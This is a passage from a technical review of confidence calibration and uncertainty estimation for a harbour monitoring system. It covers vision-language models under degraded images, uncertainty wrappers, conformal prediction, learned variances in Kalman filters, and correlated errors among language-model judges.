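- **Training.** The ImageNet models had trained on a larger collection of similar photographs, and developers had then fine-tuned them for the task. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models on skin photographs instead, corruption increased the ECE again, even for newer designs. They conclude that the stability on ImageNet comes from how the models were trained. Lehmann and colleagues did not fine-tune their encoders, so fine-tuning might have given better results.
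- **Response to the corruption.** The numbers that satellite-trained encoders produced changed less under corruption than those of general-purpose encoders. The classifier on top may therefore have had little sign that anything was wrong. This is only a correlation, and one encoder changed little but was still the least overconfident of all.

The harbour has a specialised camera and probably few labelled pictures, so its classifier would resemble the skin and satellite models more than the ImageNet ones. The studies largely agree on temperature scaling, since both found that a temperature fitted on normal images is unreliable under severe shift.

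Testing on clear images isn't a good way to choose a model either. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clear images and again at the third cloud level, the two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). The harbour should compare candidate classifiers on dark and foggy pictures.

Some researchers have tried to make the temperature more flexible. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use

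T = a × (1 − q) + b

where q is the share of the calibration examples with a confidence no higher than the current one, and a and b are positive constants fitted in advance. Answers with relatively low confidence therefore get a higher temperature. The paper reports lower calibration error than ordinary temperature scaling, including under shift. But the formula still depends only on the scores, so it can't distinguish a black frame from a clear photograph with the same scores. Chakraborty and colleagues also assume that shift changes the level of confidence but mostly preserves the ranking of the answers, which isn't always true in the dark.

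### Stated and internal confidence in the dark

In the test on darkened food photographs, Ferdous measured both stated and internal confidence for the same answers. Internal confidence was the average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. For example, an answer with two tokens whose probabilities are 0.90 and 0.98 has an internal confidence of 0.94.

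The results for Qwen2-VL in low light were as follows:

| Brightness | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well at 30% brightness, but hardly did at 15%, when a warning mattered most. Average stated confidence fell by only 0.029 from the clean images to the darkest ones, and average internal confidence by only 0.057.

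These figures are rough because each condition had about 100 images. The first two rows each depend on a single wrong answer, and the third depends on eight. In the darkest condition, the 95% interval for the AUROC of internal confidence runs from 0.48 to 0.75, so internal confidence may have been no better than guessing. The interval for stated confidence is 0.54 to 0.80, which overlaps the first, so the test doesn't show which measure was better in that condition.

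Stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, which also covered compression, blur, glare, tilt and low resolution. Ferdous warns that the wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a confidence. In a trial with five images, even the best of three prompts produced only one usable number. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 in the darkest condition, where its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.54.

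Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, with a temperature of 0.5 fitted on clean images. This reduced the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it in the darkest condition from 0.650 to 0.756. On clean images, the model's confidence was about 0.9 and its accuracy was 99%, so the correction raised its confidence. In the dark, where confidence was already far too high, the same correction raises a confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98. Temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of the confidence scores unchanged.

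Low light was the only degradation that caused such a collapse. Under the other five, Qwen2-VL's accuracy stayed at 0.87 or higher. Ferdous therefore recommends using the model's internal confidence for mild degradation, and checking image quality separately before the picture reaches the model.

### Larger models on degraded images

Larger models may be better at lowering their confidence when images get worse. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) compares vision-language models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each model, the test set a threshold of internal confidence that 90% of its answers on clean images passed. In severe low light, the larger model's internal confidence fell so much that only 39% of its answers passed, and all of those were right. For a 2-billion-parameter version, 48% passed, and 12% of those were wrong.

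Even the smaller model must have been right on at least 42% of the dark images here, compared with 22% for Qwen2-VL in Ferdous's darkest condition. This test may have been easier, so the result doesn't show that a larger model would have done well on Ferdous's pictures.

Larger models don't necessarily have useful confidence scores. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal confidence of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, stayed at about 0.999 on a standard set of questions about photographs. A threshold on that number would be useless whether or not the images were degraded.

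Many commercial models don't reveal their internal probabilities, so only their stated confidence can be measured. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three such models on corrupted images: GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. The models got worse at estimating their own uncertainty as the corruption became more severe, and they were overconfident in most of the experiments. According to Ferdous, the same study found better calibration where models refused to answer more often. Ferdous's own multiple-choice questions didn't give models the option to refuse.

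### When the inputs contradict each other

In the harbour, a clear photograph may contradict a false AIS message. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested ten models on similar conflicts. Each question originally came with a video, a sound recording and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. The models could choose either an answer or an option for insufficient evidence.

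When the models were asked the questions directly, internal confidence fell in all of them, but too little. Replacing two of the three inputs reduced Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Confidence fell more in two smaller open models. With all three inputs replaced, it dropped from 93% to 76% in VITA-1.5 and from 92% to 68% in Uni-MoE-2.

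When all three inputs were replaced, human annotators judged the evidence insufficient in about 98% of cases. Gemini 2.5 did so in about 60% of cases, and its average confidence was 97%. Some of that confidence was justified, because a model can be rightly sure that the evidence is insufficient. But the officer would need to see which answer the 97% referred to.

Asking the models to reason step by step made their confidence less informative. Six of the eight models with available probabilities then had confidence at or near 100% no matter how many inputs had been replaced. This may be because the final answer follows almost automatically from the written reasoning, so the answer's probability reflects that reasoning more than the evidence.

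The models also relied heavily on text. Replacing only the text reduced accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average. Replacing only the video reduced it by 6.1 points, and replacing only the sound barely changed it. A harbour model with the same tendency might give more weight to a written AIS position than to a photograph. Al Nazi and colleagues note that their texts may have been more informative than the other inputs, so the tendency may be weaker elsewhere.

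### Noisy and contradictory documents

Language models often answer from documents that a search system finds for them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The harbour's model might look up port notices or a ship register this way. These documents often contain contradictions. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of general-knowledge questions, even when the question was unambiguous.

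Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how such material affects stated confidence. They gave two open models with 8 billion parameters a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages:

| Added passages | Stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 3.1 | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a wrong answer | About the same | Down 9.1% | Down 16.1% |
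| On the topic but unhelpful | Higher | Down 4.6% | Down 10.7% |
| Irrelevant | Higher | Down 8.6% | Down 15.7% |

Stated confidence didn't fall in any of the three cases. With contradictory passages, expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for DeepSeek. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident, perhaps because they treat the amount of text as a sign of how much evidence they have.

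In other tests, models did become less certain when inputs got worse. *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that a search had returned. Accuracy and certainty both fell sharply for most systems on two of three sets of tasks. On the third set, which the underlying model already handled well without documents, the extra text made no difference.

*I Don't Know* (2026) tested systems based on GPT and Mistral models. When given only irrelevant text, the GPT systems answered "I don't know" in 114 of 120 cases and the Mistral systems in all 120. GPT had more trouble with incomplete text. The basic GPT system answered confidently on 22 of 30 questions with relevant text and on 19 of 30 with incomplete text. For Mistral, the number fell from 19 to 8.

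These results are compatible. A model can easily detect when none of its input is relevant to the question. Detecting a problem is harder when one good passage is mixed with bad ones, or when a document looks complete but is missing the page that matters most. The tests also measured different things: how often a model declines to answer, and how much confidence it reports when it does answer. A model that often declines can still report 90% confidence in every answer it gives.

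Extra instructions or training can make models more cautious, but this can include being more cautious when the documents are good. One extension tested in *I Don't Know* has the system reflect on its own certainty. It reduced GPT's confident answers from 19 to 6 when the text was incomplete, but also from 22 to 12 when the text was relevant.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples. The models learned to judge how useful each passage was, and then whether the passages conflicted, before answering and stating their confidence. This reduced expected calibration error by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and by 8.0% on other kinds.

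Under one of their rules, a model given contradictory passages should fall back on what it learned in training and report the confidence it would have had without any documents. That is reasonable for a question about history, but it would not suit the harbour, because a model can't learn from training where a tanker is tonight. When AIS and radar disagree, the model should lower its confidence and report the disagreement to the officer.

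## Estimating error rates from measured input quality

Engineers can estimate a model's error rate by measuring input quality separately and looking up how often the model was wrong under similar conditions in testing. This helps because a classifier's confidence can stay high on a black frame, while a brightness measurement will show that the frame is black. The method works with any model, even one whose internals are secret, but it needs labelled test cases from bad conditions and covers only the conditions that somebody measures.

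The simplest version is an input-quality gate, a fixed test that an input must pass before it reaches the model. The harbour's software could compute each frame's average brightness and report "image too dark to classify" instead of a label when the brightness is below some limit. This would have stopped the black frame, but a gate doesn't distinguish among the frames that pass, so one just above the limit looks as trustworthy as one taken at noon.

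### How an uncertainty wrapper works

An uncertainty wrapper gives each set of conditions its own error rate. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the method, and Gerber and colleagues describe how to build one:

1. Engineers list quality factors, the conditions likely to affect the model's errors, and choose a way to measure each. For rain, this could be a rain sensor or a second neural network that detects rain in the image.
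2. They run the model on labelled examples and record the quality factors and whether each answer was right.
3. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. The tree is a series of questions such as "Is the brightness below 20%?", which the algorithm chooses to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. Cases that give the same answers to the questions end up in the same group.
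4. The engineers run a second set of labelled examples through the finished tree and count the errors in each group. They can't reuse the first set, because the algorithm chose its questions to fit that set. The second set must also have the same mix of conditions as real use.
5. From each count, software computes an upper bound on the group's error rate.

When a new photograph arrives, the wrapper measures its quality factors, finds its group and reports that group's error bound. People can read the tree, so an officer can see that a label's high error estimate is due to fog.

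### The bound for one group

Suppose the harbour's tree has three groups, with these results on the second set of examples:

| Group | Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on, clear | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.9% |
| Lights on, fog | 300 | 24 | 8% | 12% |
| Lights out | 60 | 42 | 70% | 83% |

The first group had no errors, but that doesn't prove that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 500 right answers in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This chance is 1% when

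p = 1 − 0.01^(1/500) = 0.0092

If the true error rate were above 0.92%, the chance of finding no errors would have been less than 1%. The other two bounds come from the same reasoning, using the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of each possible number of errors.

The 99% confidence level applies to each group separately. In a tree with 50 groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as about 40%. A higher confidence level reduces this risk but needs more data. At 99.9% confidence, a bound of 0.92% takes about 750 error-free cases instead of 500.

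The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 500 photographs come from only ten nights, and the classifier tends to do well or badly for a whole night at a time, they provide little more evidence than ten independent cases. Ten successes in a row give an upper bound of 37% on the error rate.

### Checking the scope

These bounds hold only within the intended use, so a wrapper checks separately whether the current case falls inside it. The check can compare a measurement with a fixed limit, or current data with the data developers used to build the model. Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser. At a location in Germany, the chance of an error is below 0.2% in dry weather and below 1.7% in rain of 7 mm an hour, both with 99.99% confidence. New York is outside the intended use, so the upper bound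 there is 100%, even on a dry day.

Sometimes the scope check gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If q is the chance that the case is out of scope and u is the group's bound, then counting every out-of-scope answer as wrong gives

total error ≤ q + (1 − q) × u

With q at 2% and u at 0.92%, the total is 2.9%. Most of that comes from doubt about the scope, so more test photographs from clear nights would hardly reduce it.

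### Tests on traffic signs and blood cells

For *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used 1,307 series of photographs from cars approaching German traffic signs. They added nine kinds of simulated defect, including rain, haze, motion blur and dirt on the lens. In the calibration and test images, the defects followed historical weather records and real street locations. The decision tree that sorted images into groups was at most eight questions deep, and each group had at least 200 calibration images. The confidence level was 99.9%. The study mainly concerns wrappers that combine repeated images of one sign, but the researchers also tested a basic wrapper that judges each image alone.

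The classifier misread 7.9% of the test images. Groß and colleagues evaluated the wrapper with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Estimating 7.9% for every image would score 0.0726, and the basic wrapper scored 0.0661. Underestimated error rates contributed only 0.000007 to that score. The wrapper's estimates were therefore very rarely too low, but they separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than a constant would. Most of the errors probably had little to do with the nine defects.

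*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) reported better separation on data from flow cytometry, in which lasers measure blood cells one at a time. Small neural networks identified each cell's type. There were about 65,000 measurements from each of 100 healthy donors, with 33 donors used for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. The quality factors included how many other cells gave similar signals and whether those cells received the same label. At 99% confidence, the best version of the wrapper scored about 35% lower than a constant estimate for natural killer cells, 45% lower for lymphocytes and over 90% lower for B cells (lower is better). These improvements are slightly overstated because the best of several versions was picked on the test data. The quality factors also described individual cells, unlike rain, which affects every sign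 in the picture.

The wrapper also turned the estimates for single cells into a range for the whole sample. In the harbour, 20 vessels labelled "fishing vessel" with a 5% bound and 30 vessels given other labels with a 10% bound would give a range of 19 to 23 fishing vessels. For most blood samples, the range included the true share of cells. For a few it was too narrow, including one in which the classifier had made a serious mistake. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that cells from the same donor are not independent, and add that collecting independent cells would require an unrealistic number of donors.

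A close look at three samples with high uncertainty found three different causes. In one, the classifier was right and the human labels were wrong. In another, two cell types overlapped in the measurements, so only a new sample or different markers would help. In the third, the classifier was wrong and a manual check would have corrected it. The high uncertainty estimates showed the user which samples to check, but not what to do about them.

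Neither study included a scope check, because every test case was within scope. In the traffic-sign test, the researchers also knew how strong the defects were because they had added them themselves, but a working system has to measure rain and dirt with sensors that make errors.

### Jumps between groups

A tree's estimates can change abruptly. Gerber and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector whose estimated error jumps when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 m to 15.1 m. In the harbour, the estimate for an approaching ship could switch between 1% and 12% as the measured fog varies around the limit. The bounds are still valid for the groups, but an officer could reasonably find these jumps baffling.

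Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth the jumps, using simulated street scenes with about 400,000 cases each for calibration and evaluation. Some methods blended the estimates of neighbouring groups, and others averaged many trees. Only a random forest, which averages many ordinary trees, had a better (lower) Brier score than the single tree, at 0.119 against 0.122. The other four scored between 0.136 and 0.163. The part of the score due to underestimated errors rose from less than a millionth to between 0.06 and 0.11.

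Some of that rise may occur because the measure compares cases that have the same estimate, and smoothing can give almost every case its own. A single wrong answer then looks overconfident unless its estimated error was 100%. But the blended figure is also no longer an upper bound for any group, which removes the main reason to use a wrapper. The harbour could instead stop the flicker without weakening the bound by keeping the higher of the two estimates until the fog has clearly passed the limit.

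### Missing inputs

An input can also be missing, as when a ship's AIS message contains no speed. Software often fills the gap with a typical value, which can turn missing data into inaccurate data (Hagn, Heinrich and colleagues, *Handling imperfection*). *Missing Values in Empirical Research* (Schaefer, Lang and colleagues, 2026) explains that filling gaps with the average generally understates the variance. Multiple imputation instead fills each gap several times with different plausible values and measures how much the results vary. It gives reliable results if the data are "missing at random", meaning that whether a value is missing depends only on the values that are present.

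Kubillus and Obermeier (2026) argue in *Missing Something?*, a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems, that confidence scores usually ignore missing values. Their method includes the resulting uncertainty in the score. On four datasets, it gave better-calibrated confidence than competing methods and worked across different proportions of missing data, without reducing accuracy.

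*Missing Value Uncertainty*, by Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, defines "hard confidence" as the probability that a classifier's answer would stay the same if the missing values arrived. Suppose a classifier is 55% confident that a ship is a fishing vessel, whatever the ship's missing speed turns out to be. Hard confidence is then 100%, and there is no point in asking for the speed. Now suppose a low speed would make the classifier almost certain of "fishing vessel" and a high speed almost certain of "patrol boat". Its present confidence might also be about 55%, but a radio call to ask for the speed would make it almost certain of one or the other.

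One way to estimate hard confidence is to have a generative model draw many versions of the missing part and classify each. Burnett and colleagues instead train a second network to predict directly how the answers would vary. They covered the top or bottom half of photographs of faces and asked about hair colour, glasses and smiles. In their timing, direct prediction took 0.9 seconds, while drawing 30 versions took 5,465 seconds. After adjustment, both methods had calibration errors of about 0.006 for blond hair. For smiles, the error was 0.070 with direct prediction and 0.014 with drawn versions.

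The pattern of the gaps also affects calibration. One test used maps from a computer game, with gaps mostly in occupied areas. The calibration error was 0.136 for a network trained with gaps mostly in empty areas, 0.086 for one trained with random gaps, and 0.053 for one trained with the same pattern as the test. Gaps in the harbour's data are unlikely to be random, since a smuggler has a reason to switch off the AIS transponder.

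Separating missing data from difficult cases is also useful in medicine, where missing data calls for another test and a difficult case calls for a specialist. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) describes a model that raises a prediction's uncertainty when important tests are missing. The benefit was marginal, which the paper attributes to its data, where only the spinal-fluid tests were often missing.

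With text, software can measure how much a language model's answers vary. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, Van Buuren (2026) truncated the passages that GPT-4o mini needed to answer 400 questions, and asked each question ten times. Van Buuren measured confidence by the share of the most common answer and by entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answer k. If five of the ten answers agree, the first measure is 0.5 regardless of the other five, but entropy is 0.69 if the other five agree with one another and 1.50 if they are all different.

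Among 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 while the share of the most common answer was still 0.52. Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely, but Van Buuren had selected these questions partly because their entropy was high without the passage. Across all 400 questions, entropy's advantage was small. Neither measure helps when the model repeats one wrong answer, as it did for about 10% of the questions when it had no passage.

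### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a set of answers instead of an error estimate to one answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that it works with any trained model and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. For the harbour classifier and a target of 90%, the steps could be:

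1. Take 99 labelled photographs that the classifier has not trained on. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n photographs, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new photograph, report every category whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 0.3. A clear photograph might produce only "fishing vessel", while a hazy one might produce "fishing vessel or tug". The probability that the set contains the correct category is at least 90%.

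This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new photograph and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A black frame from the night the lights failed doesn't meet this condition if all the old photographs were clear. If "fishing vessel" scored 0.88 for that frame, the set would contain only that category and look as certain as it does for a clear photograph.

Even with exchangeable photographs, the guarantee holds only on average across all conditions. If nine nights in ten are clear, the sets could be right 95% of the time on clear nights and 45% on dark ones and still reach 90% overall.

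One repair is to calculate a separate threshold for each quality group, such as clear, foggy and dark. The software must then identify each new photograph's group, and each group needs its own labelled examples. A 90% target needs at least nine examples per group, but with only nine there is about a 13% chance that the resulting threshold gives sets that contain the correct label less than 80% of the time. This can happen because the usual guarantee is only an average over possible sets of labelled examples. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for a single predictor instead.

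The other repair is to reweight the old examples to match new conditions. If 10% of them are foggy but 40% of this month's nights are, each foggy example gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 and each clear one gets 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67. Engineers must know these proportions or estimate them from unlabelled photographs. They must also assume that fog has become more common but still affects the classifier in the same way. Reweighting cannot help if none of the old examples are foggy.

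*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. The wrapper gave more reliable error estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets of answers, a combination of the two adapted best to individual conditions. The wrapper is probably better for a duty officer who needs one label and its chance of error.

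### What a lookup can miss

All these methods depend on the conditions engineers thought to measure. For example, the harbour might not measure salt on the camera lens. If the calibration photographs were taken with the usual amount of salt, the bound for clear nights is right on average, but it may be too low when the lens has more salt than usual. If the salt built up only after calibration, the bound may be wrong even on average. The harbour could look for such changes by having someone check a random sample of labels each month and comparing the errors with the bounds.

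Rare combinations of factors are a problem even when every factor is measured. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, and few harbours will have labelled photographs of a ship taken at night, in fog, through a dirty lens. The tree puts such cases into larger groups, whose average error rate may be much lower than theirs. Smaller groups give looser bounds. With 200 cases and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at 99.9% confidence is still 3.4%. Kläs suggests adding synthetic examples of rare conditions, but the bounds then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

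An adversary can also attack when conditions are good. A smuggler could disguise a boat's outline and arrive on a clear night with the quay lights on. The wrapper would then report an error rate below 0.9%, but the harbour calculated that figure from boats whose crews were not trying to fool the classifier. Measuring the light with a separate sensor would not help, because the light really is good.

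## Using neural network outputs inside a fusion system

Fusion engineers already have methods for weighing measurements, checking the reported variance and avoiding double counting. These methods only partly transfer to neural networks. A network can learn to output a variance, and a Kalman filter can use it as measurement noise, but the resulting filters are usually overconfident in tests. A single network also tends to repeat its errors from frame to frame, and different language models often make the same errors.

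### Training a network to output a variance

Suppose the harbour has a network that estimates a ship's distance from a photograph. Developers can add a second output for the variance and train both together, an approach that Loquercio and colleagues credit to Kendall and colleagues. The training loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Without its constant term, it is

loss = (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

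where y is the true distance, μ the estimate and σ² the variance. The first term penalises a large error with a small variance. The second penalises a large variance, so the network can't reduce its loss by giving every photograph a huge one. If the error is 4 m, the loss is 8.0 when σ is 1 m, 1.9 when it is 4 m and 2.8 when it is 16 m.

Photographs don't need variance labels, because training pushes σ² towards the average squared error on photographs that look alike. Foggy photographs therefore get a larger variance if the errors in fog are larger. But if the training set contains no black frames, the variance for a black frame could be anything. The variance will be too small if the network fits its training photographs more closely than new ones, so developers need to check it on separate data.

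### Using the variance in a Kalman filter

The learned variance replaces the fixed measurement noise R. The filter then gives a foggy photograph less weight than a clear one, and the variance it reports changes with the quality of each photograph.

Many systems don't go this far. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) notes that most multi-object trackers use a fixed R, as if every detection were equally good. Others derive R from the detector's confidence. *A Modular Pipeline for 3D Object Tracking Using RGB Cameras* (2025) multiplies the standard deviation by (2 − c)¹⁰, where c is the confidence. The factor is 2.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 58 at 0.5. The formula doesn't tie the result to measured position errors. For a black frame with a confidence of 0.88, it would only triple the standard deviation.

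*A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026) trains a network to predict the standard deviation of position measurements, then blends the matrix built from those predictions with a fixed one. This should limit the effect of a badly wrong prediction.

A filter can also reject a network's output completely. *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy for Air–Water Robotic Tracking* (2026) accepts a position from a camera tracker only if the network's confidence is high enough and the innovation, the movement and the change in apparent size are all plausible. Otherwise the filter keeps its own prediction. The last three checks can catch a confident error because they don't use the network's confidence.

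### What the consistency tests find

*CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) tested Kalman filters that track road users from a neural detector's output. The tests used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and compared nine quantities per object, including position, size and velocity, with their true values. If a filter reports its uncertainty correctly, its normalised estimation error squared (NEES) should therefore average 9. The best filter averaged 20.4, so its errors were about 1.5 times as large as it reported. NEES exceeded the 95% limit in 24.6% of cases instead of 5%, and no tracker in the comparison passed the consistency test.

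That best filter took R from the detector's measured errors. Noise settings that track well can be useless for describing error. When Osterburg and colleagues instead chose both noise settings to maximise a standard tracking score, the score rose from 73.5 to 73.8, but the average NEES rose to 2,092.

Measuring the noise wasn't enough either. Filters with both noise settings measured on the test data still had an average NEES of about 43. Occasional large errors alone don't explain this, because the average would still be 9 if the errors were independent over time and had the measured covariance. Errors that persist from frame to frame are a likely cause, although Osterburg and colleagues didn't test for them. Detections matched to the wrong vehicle could have a similar effect.

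Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, trained a network to compute the gain itself, along with the covariances of the estimate and the innovation. For several quantities, the loss has the form

½ (eᵀ P⁻¹ e + log |P|)

where e is the error, P its reported covariance and |P| the determinant of P. The first term is half the NEES. A second loss of the same form uses the innovation and its covariance, so it contains the normalised innovation squared (NIS).

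Even with both losses, the filter failed the tests on nuScenes, where its camera measurements came from a neural detector. Only 60% of the position NEES values and 60% of the NIS values fell in the range that should contain 90% of them. Two conventional filters did worse on NEES, at 34% and 37%, but nobody had tuned them closely to these data.

The new filter's reported variance was too large in most cases and far too small in some, so multiplying every variance by the same factor wouldn't fix it. With the highest 5% of NEES values left out, a consistent filter would have a median NEES of about 1.3 and a mean of about 1.7. This one had a median of 0.44 and a mean of 4.5.

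*CoCo-InEKF* (2026) reports a better result for a filter that estimates a robot's motion. A network supplies covariances for the robot's physical contacts instead of a yes-or-no judgement about each one. On 100 dance movements, the filter was at least as consistent as a version given ground-truth information that a working robot wouldn't have, even though the training hadn't targeted consistency. Learned variances can therefore work, but developers have to test them on the system that will use them.

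### Why ten agreeing frames are not ten observations

If dirt on a traffic sign makes a neural network misread it in one camera frame, the network will probably misread it in the next. In the harbour, suppose that salt on the lens makes the classifier give the same wrong label in every frame during 5% of ships' approaches. In the other 95%, each frame has a separate 5% chance of a wrong label. A single frame then has a 9.75% chance of being labelled wrongly.

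If errors were independent, the chance of ten wrong frames in a row would be 0.0975¹⁰, or less than one in ten billion. The true chance is 5%. All ten frames are right in 0.95 × 0.95¹⁰ = 57% of approaches, so when all ten agree, the label is wrong in

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.57) = 8%

of cases. That is hardly better than a single frame. A majority vote over all approaches is wrong about 5% of the time, so in this example unanimous labels are less reliable than the average vote. The salt always produces unanimity, while a stray disagreement shows that the fault isn't a lasting one.

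A common way to express the loss is the effective number of observations:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of observations and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example ρ is 0.49, so ten frames are worth about 1.9 independent ones. However many frames the camera takes, they can't be worth more than 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.1.

### An uncertainty wrapper for a series of frames

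The timeseries-aware wrapper learns from whole series how often a combined answer is wrong, instead of assuming that frames are independent. Groß and colleagues tested it on series of ten traffic-sign photographs. Taking a majority vote at each frame over the labels so far reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame, partly because the sign gets larger as the car approaches.

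The vote also needs an error estimate. If three frames have estimated error rates of 8%, 5% and 10%, multiplying them as if they were independent gives 0.04%. Software could instead use the lowest or highest of the three estimates.

The wrapper instead adds four facts about the series to its decision tree: the share of frames that agree with the voted label, the number of frames, the number of different labels, and the total certainty of the agreeing frames. The Brier score in the table measures the error of the estimates (lower is better), and giving every vote the same estimate would score 0.0526:

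| Error estimate for the vote | Brier score | Part due to underestimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame's estimate | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates gave a reasonable Brier score but by far the most overconfidence. The wrapper was best on both measures and gave 65.9% of cases an error bound of 0.72%. Using just two of the four facts, the share of agreeing frames and the total certainty, gave the full improvement.

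The stated 99.9% confidence in these bounds is probably too high, because the calibration images were not independent. They came from only 392 series, each reused with 28 simulated weather settings. The harbour would need labelled approaches by many different ships, and a tracker that starts a new series when a different ship appears.

### Language models make the same mistakes

A harbour could ask several language models to check the briefing and accept it if most agree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies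 had built them. When one model graded another, it also tended to accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

The overlap can be even larger in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

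Numerical forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of "judges", language models that grade text. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, they were worth 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators were worth 5.8 on the same questions, so ambiguous questions don't explain all of the overlap between the models' votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

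Newer models don't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Together, their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right slightly less often than the three-model majority (91.5% against 93.3%) because the small models were less accurate.

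### What replaces covariance for text

Covariance can't be computed directly from text answers such as "fishing vessel" and "tug" because one can't be subtracted from the other. Researchers instead give the models questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and compute the correlation between the models' errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts how often two models give the same wrong answer over repeated runs.

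These measures are good for discounting agreement but less useful for improving the answer. The standard methods Kohli tried for weighting the judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues show that the average correlation can mislead, because it can fall while the majority vote gets worse if a small group of judges fails together. The correlation also depends on the questions, so a harbour would have to measure it on briefings like its own.

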